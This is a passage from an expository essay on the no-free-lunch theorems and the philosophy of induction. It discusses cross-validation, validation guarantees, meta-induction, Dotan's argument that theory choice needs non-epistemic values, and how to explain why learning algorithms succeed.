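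More recently, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) directly tested the idea of learning from all programs in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They start with two networks with random weights. One writes programs in a minimal general-purpose language, and the other trains to predict each next byte of the programs' output. The program writer gets a higher reward when its programs push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. The learner never trains on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images, speech and melodies improved steadily as the computing budget grew.

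Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on programs drawn from a fixed prior in Solomonoff's style. These networks improved much more slowly, so access to every possible program was not enough without a way to choose useful ones. The experiment still used some natural data, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using text and DNA sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues add that training on computer-generated sequences does not logically determine how a network behaves on other inputs. Some of the success must therefore come from a bias already in the networks and the training method.

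### What the evidence can establish

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in deciding which models to build, because the theorems' assumptions are "completely misaligned with the real world". This is hard to dispute for the data they examined, but their sample favors data with patterns people can find. Reviews and speech are meant to be understood, and researchers rarely publish a dataset in which nobody can find a pattern. The success of one kind of network on many such datasets shows that they share some structure, but it is weaker evidence about phenomena that nobody has managed to predict.

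Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity helps explain the success of modern AI, but object that arguing from success so far leads back to the problem of learning from past problems. Goldblum and colleagues similarly concede, in their list of limitations, that mathematics cannot prove facts about the distribution of real datasets.

The evidence can still change the mind of someone who was merely doubtful. The reviews take up about 3.5 billion fewer bits in their original order than when shuffled. Someone who had given order in such text a probability of only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ would now be practically certain that the order in those files was real. But the files fit equally well with the hypothesis that the order ends with the last file. Rejecting that hypothesis because it needs an arbitrary stopping point already assumes the preference for simplicity that the evidence was supposed to support.

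## What follows for scientific method

Scientists test theories on new data, choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and sometimes ask why their methods work at all. Philosophers and computer scientists have used the no-free-lunch theorems to draw conclusions about all three activities.

### Testing theories on new data

A theory may fit the data its inventors had only because they adjusted it to fit. According to Wolpert, scientists therefore compare how well several theories predict experiments that played no part in devising them, and assume that the most accurate theory will probably also do best in later experiments. He calls this a central assumption of the scientific method and identifies it with cross-validation, which applies the same test to algorithms. Engineers have also built cross-validation into programs that search for the best value of a function, and Wolpert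 reports that these programs then find the best solution faster.

That record is past experience, so it cannot justify the assumption. Anti-cross-validation must beat guessing under some prior, as shown earlier by Wolpert's choice between a majority rule, which predicts the more common verdict, and an anti-majority rule, which predicts the less common one. Wolpert does not describe such a prior.

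For example, suppose the maker of a sample box always packs four tasty kinds and four bad ones, and all 70 ways of choosing the tasty kinds are equally likely. An eater who doesn't know this tries six kinds and predicts whether the other two are tasty.

| Verdicts on the six tried kinds | Number of targets | Mistakes by cross-validation | Mistakes by anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of one verdict, two of the other | 30 | 2 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 |
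| Three of each | 40 | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

In the first row, suppose that four of the six tried kinds were tasty. The eater hides each tried kind in turn and uses both candidate rules to predict it from the other five. Tasty kinds are always a majority of those five, so the majority rule predicts "tasty" every time and is right four times out of six. Cross-validation therefore selects the majority rule, which predicts that both untried kinds are tasty. Both are bad, because the eater has already found all four tasty kinds. Over all 70 targets, cross-validation is wrong 71 per cent of the time and anti-cross-validation 29 per cent.

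The two figures add up to 100 per cent because the two candidates always contradict each other. Wolpert states this sum only for worlds in which every case has the same label, but it holds for any target whenever the two procedures select different candidates. Because such priors exist, Wolpert concludes that no method of this kind is guaranteed to succeed wherever some method does.

The example shows that a world can favour anti-cross-validation without being chaotic or bizarre. A fixed quota is enough, and the belief that quotas are rare itself comes from experience. The example is still no reason to use anti-cross-validation on an ordinary shelf of oatmeal.

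### What validation guarantees

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation with a guarantee that does not depend on a prior. In its simplest form, the user splits n observations into two halves, trains m methods on the first half, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the second. The expected risk of the chosen method's predictions then exceeds that of the best method by at most

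√(ln m / n).

This follows from the bound for empirical risk minimisation. After the first half, each method has settled on its predictions, so the user is choosing among m fixed hypotheses with n/2 fresh observations. Putting m and n/2 into the earlier formula, √(ln|F|/(2n)), gives the new one. With 100 methods and 1,000 observations, the bound is about 0.068. (The comparison is with the best method trained on half the data, which may do worse than the same method trained on all of it.)

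Like anti-ERM, anti-cross-validation comes as close to the worst candidate as cross-validation comes to the best. If the expected risks of the 100 methods range from 0.1 to 0.5, cross-validation has an expected risk of at most 0.168, and anti-cross-validation has an expected risk of at least 0.432.

They also give an example in which testing a method on its training data would be useless. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the label of a new case by a majority vote among the k most similar cases in the training data. With k = 1, it makes no mistakes on the training data, because each observation is its own nearest neighbour. A user who judged by fit alone would therefore always choose k = 1, which often predicts new cases badly. Training on half of 1,000 observations leaves at most 500 values of k to compare, and validation on the other half comes within 0.079 of the best error rate.

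The guarantee also depends on how many candidates the user has tried. A statistician who picks functions at random until one gets 20 reserved cases right will need about a million attempts. With a million candidates, the bound is 0.59, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.24 for ten theories proposed in advance. To judge a test, readers therefore need to know how many theories failed as well as which one passed.

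All of this assumes that the observations and the future cases are independent draws from one source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this assumption can be weakened somewhat, roughly to the source not changing over time, but not much further. The box of oatmeal violates the assumption, because each kind the eater tries changes what is left.

Scientific tests often violate it too. Nineteenth-century physicists tested Newton's laws of motion on planets, pendulums and projectiles, all of which move far more slowly than light. Those tests were not a random sample from any source that included particles moving at nearly the speed of light, for which Newton's laws fail. Scientists value tests under new conditions because they can expose such failures, but the guarantee does not cover inferences from old conditions to new ones.

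### Watching a rival method

An eater with many boxes could discover the quota's effect without knowing that the quota exists. Suppose a meta-inductivist opens 1,000 boxes, sees what cross-validation and anti-cross-validation predict for each, and weights the two methods by their track records. The regret bound for two methods and 1,000 rounds is about 0.019. Anti-cross-validation is wrong 29 per cent of the time on average, so the meta-inductivist's average loss is at most about 0.30, compared with 0.71 for someone who used cross-validation in every box.

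This illustrates Schurz's reply to Wolpert that a rival can join the pool if its predictions are accessible. Schurz calls a contest without such access a *prediction tournament*, and his theorem does not cover it.

This is a substantial restriction in science, because a research group can follow a competitor's published forecasts but not a theory that nobody has thought of yet. The bound is also informative only after many rounds, and some theories face only a few decisive tests. Where a long public record exists, as in weather forecasting, Schurz's answer is good, and it doesn't assume that the weather is a series of independent draws.

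### Dotan's argument about values

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit all the data so far, and philosophers have long debated what may guide the choice. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers often call these *epistemic values* because they are supposed to help people reach the truth. Moral, political and practical aims are *non-epistemic values*. Few philosophers dispute that these may influence which questions scientists study, but they disagree about whether these values may also influence which theory scientists accept as true.

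Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, uses the theorems to argue that non-epistemic values are essential to theory choice. Earlier arguments for this conclusion drew on particular episodes in the history of science or on politically sensitive research. Dotan (2018), in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, mentions two objections to them, that the episodes may show only that scientists are imperfect and that the conclusion may not extend to more theoretical fields. A theorem about all learning algorithms would avoid both objections.

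Dotan treats a learning algorithm as a procedure for choosing a theory, since it takes data and returns a general hypothesis. According to the theorems, all such procedures have the same average performance when the possible situations are unrestricted. Dotan infers that they are "equally likely to produce true hypotheses", and that predictive accuracy therefore cannot favour one theory over another.

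Dotan concludes that simplicity and other epistemic values are not enough by themselves for scientists to choose between theories. These values count as epistemic only because people think they lead to true theories, and choosing the simplest theory is another procedure to which the theorems apply. Dotan therefore considers non-epistemic values the natural candidates for settling the choice.

### The cube factory

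Critics of Dotan attack the first step because it gives every possible target the same weight. Dotan defends equal weights as a way of making no assumptions, which is the reasoning behind the principle of indifference. The critics answer with a paradox that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand, adapting the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version.

A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and a data scientist who knows nothing else about them has to predict their sizes. Customers ask about size in different ways, and each way divides the cubes into ranges that can serve as labels. By the theorem, a prediction with k possible labels is right for one in every k targets.

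| What the customer asks about | Labels | Probability of the first label |
|---|---|---|
| Side length, in ranges of 1 cm | 2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face, in ranges of 1 cm² | 4 | 1/4 |
| Volume, in ranges of 1 cm³ | 8 | 1/8 |

The first label covers the same cubes in every row, because a cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when its face has an area of at most 1 cm² and its volume is at most 1 cm³. Applying the theorem to all three questions would therefore give one proposition three different probabilities, which is incoherent. To avoid this, the data scientist has to treat one description as the right one. That choice is an assumption about the cubes, and the argument was supposed to work without any such assumptions.

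The premise of equal weights also implies a stronger conclusion than Dotan wants. After six bad bowls of oatmeal, the theory that every kind is tasty has been wrong six times. Under equal weights, it is still expected to be correct for half of the untried kinds, the same as the theory that no kind is tasty. If accuracy gives no reason to prefer one surviving theory to another, it also gives no reason to prefer a surviving theory to a refuted one when predicting new cases. Evidence would then have no role in prediction, which is scepticism about induction rather than a reason to bring in values.

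### From assumptions to values

The cube paradox is not decisive against Dotan's argument. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that the argument needs only the premise that data alone never determine which theory to choose. The results showing that no learner is universal support this premise without assigning weights to the possible worlds.

The weaker premise makes it harder to argue that the theorems pose a new problem. Dotan holds that the theorems' challenge differs from Hume's problem and from other ways in which evidence can fail to settle which theory to accept. The most distinctive part of the challenge, the claim that all theories have the same expected accuracy, requires equal weights. Without equal weights, the challenge reduces to the familiar point that more than one theory fits the data, which Sterkenburg thinks the theorems only make more precise.

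The weakest step in both versions of the argument is the move from the need for further assumptions to the need for values. In Sterkenburg's example from crystallography, a chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples do. The conclusion requires a further assumption, such as the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. That principle is a claim about crystals, and the chemist adopts it because it seems true, not because it would be profitable or just.

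Dotan could ask what justifies the principle. If the answer appeals to more evidence, using that evidence requires further assumptions, and so on. Sterkenburg accepts that the chemist may have no ultimate justification, but denies that values would provide one, since they would then solve Hume's problem.

If the eater has bought a year's supply of hot, bright oatmeal, the purchase is a reason to hope it is tasty, and perhaps to try another bowl before throwing the rest away, but it has no bearing on how the oatmeal will taste. By Dotan's own premise, choosing theories by their social benefits is also just another learning algorithm, with the same average performance as the others. Values could still break a tie when somebody has to act, but tossing a coin could do the same.

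Sterkenburg distinguishes the reasons that move someone to make a choice from the reasons that would justify it. The chemist's motive is epistemic even if the justification for the choice is incomplete. Dotan's argument requires values to justify the choice, and nothing in the theorems makes them suitable for that.

Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that values and practical aims are unavoidable in real machine learning, and discusses an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers trained it on postcodes from letters handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Whether this handwriting was representative enough depended partly on what the system was for. The designers also measured error by squared distance because their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes, which was a practical reason rather than a reason to think that the network's answers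 would be true.

Moral values have a clearer role in deciding how much evidence is enough. Sterkenburg takes an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, who compares two uses of a program that detects people in images. If the program switches on office lights, a mistake hardly matters, but if it steers a car, a mistake can kill someone. The designer of the car should therefore demand greater accuracy. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. It requires only that predictions can be wrong and that mistakes have consequences, both of which people understood long before the no-free-lunch theorems.

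### Why inference works so well

Wolpert accepts that people often predict successfully and asks how they do so, given the theorems and how little they know in advance. In his 1996 paper, he called this "a rather profound (if somewhat philosophical) paradox." Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote this remark and think their own account, on which algorithms rely on local assumptions, does not fully answer Wolpert's question, because it does not explain why people so often make suitable assumptions.

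Why predictions have succeeded is a different question from Hume's, which asks what justifies induction, though the two are easy to confuse. An explanation of past success may use any true fact, including facts learned by induction. For example, the eater's predictions have worked because one mill made all the oats to one recipe. This explains the successes, but a sceptic could still ask why the next batch should be the same. A justification also need not explain success. The regret bound may give someone a reason to follow the best methods in a pool, but it doesn't explain why any of those methods has predicted well.

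Evolution does not provide an explanation in the toy model of Ebtekar and colleagues, where creatures survive by giving the right answer for each day's new number. Selection never improves the survivors' chances of answering the next number correctly, because all functions are equally common at the start.

Selection works if we change the model slightly. Suppose the right answer is always the number itself, one creature in a thousand computes this function, and the others compute functions chosen at random. After three days, about 87 per cent of the survivors compute the right function, and 88 per cent of all the survivors live through the fourth day. Selection explains this success only when combined with two facts about the creatures' world: the original population contained far more creatures with the right function than a uniform distribution would give, and the right answer followed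 the same rule every day.

Natural selection may explain why people expect heat from a flame, provided that flames were hot throughout their ancestors' evolution. Wolpert's question then no longer seems paradoxical, because the theorems never ruled out a world that suits its inhabitants. But the explanation relies on a regular past, so it cannot show that the regularity will continue. It also leaves much about science unexplained, since selection for avoiding fires did not obviously prepare people to do particle physics.

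### Reliability without proof

Some philosophers think that a good explanation of success is nearly all the justification induction needs. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz discusses *justification externalism*, which he associates with James Van Cleve. On this view, a reliable method justifies the beliefs it produces, even if nobody can show that it is reliable.

An externalist can accept every no-free-lunch theorem. The theorems show that any method fails in some possible worlds, or that no method has an advantage when all worlds count equally. But if oats are uniform in the actual world, someone who expects each bowl to be like the earlier ones is using a reliable method, whatever would happen in other worlds. If externalism is correct, this person's beliefs about tomorrow's bowl are justified even if they have never considered Hume's problem.

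The main objection is Roger White's reliability principle, under which people who have considered whether their method is reliable need some justification for believing that it is. An ordinary case makes this plausible. Suppose a cook wonders whether an old thermometer works and has no evidence either way. Even if the thermometer is accurate, the cook should not rely on it to decide whether the chicken is safe to eat.

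Schurz accepts the principle and thinks that abandoning it is a serious drawback of externalism, because counter-induction or divinely guided clairvoyance could then be justified in the same way. An externalist will answer that these methods would be justified only if they were reliable, and that they are not. But the evidence that they are unreliable is their poor record so far, and expecting that record to continue is an induction. Externalism therefore supports only the conclusion that people's inductive beliefs are justified if induction is reliable, and people have to use induction to establish that it is. An externalist regards this circularity as harmless as long as induction really is reliable, but the sceptic wanted a reason that did not depend on its reliability.

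White's principle is most convincing for particular instruments and methods that can be checked independently. The cook can check the thermometer in boiling water, but nobody can check memory without relying on remembered results, or check induction as a whole without inferring from cases already observed. If the principle applies to these basic sources of belief, it threatens far more than induction. It also oddly implies that a person may have justified beliefs about breakfast and then lose them when a philosopher asks whether the method is reliable, despite learning nothing new about the food.

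No method that uses only data is reliable in every possible situation, so calling a method reliable means little unless someone specifies the situations. Betting on the majority verdict is reliable for bowls from one uniform source and unreliable for boxes with a quota. If an eater uses the rule on both, an externalist has to say which range of cases determines whether a given belief is justified, and the theorems don't settle that.

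### A test for explanations of learning

Some researchers use the theorems to test explanations of why a learning algorithm works. They argue that an explanation must be wrong or incomplete if it doesn't include what the world has to be like for the algorithm to work.

The test depends only on the weaker results, which do not weight the possible worlds. An explanation that mentions only the algorithm's own properties is not enough to account for the algorithm's success in this world, because the algorithm has the same properties in every world, including those where it predicts badly.

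A common explanation of deep learning fails the test, namely that neural networks learn well because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. A network has this ability even when the labels are random and nothing about new cases can be learned. A list with a blank for the verdict on each of the eight kinds of oatmeal can also represent all 256 targets, but filling in six of the blanks does not predict the other two. A network must be able to represent the right answer to learn it, but this ability does not explain why the network finds it.

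The validation guarantee passes the test only in part. It explains why the chosen method does nearly as well as the best candidate, but not why any candidate is good. It also states the condition it requires, that all cases come from one source. Wilson's account of neural networks goes further because it relies on the fact that a trained network both fits its data and compresses well. That fact depends on the data, and anyone can check it.

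An adequate explanation of a method's success has to say which regularity the method exploits. "The world is regular" names a condition, but it is too vague to explain why any particular method succeeds. Even the box of oatmeal follows a strict rule, and that rule makes cross-validation fail there. The explanation should also account for the method's failures, since people who predict eclipses centuries ahead cannot predict next month's lottery numbers.

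Scientists can use an explanation of why their predictions work even if they have no answer to Hume. If the eater's predictions work because all the oats come from one mill, the eater has a reason to start tasting again when a new miller's name appears on the bag.
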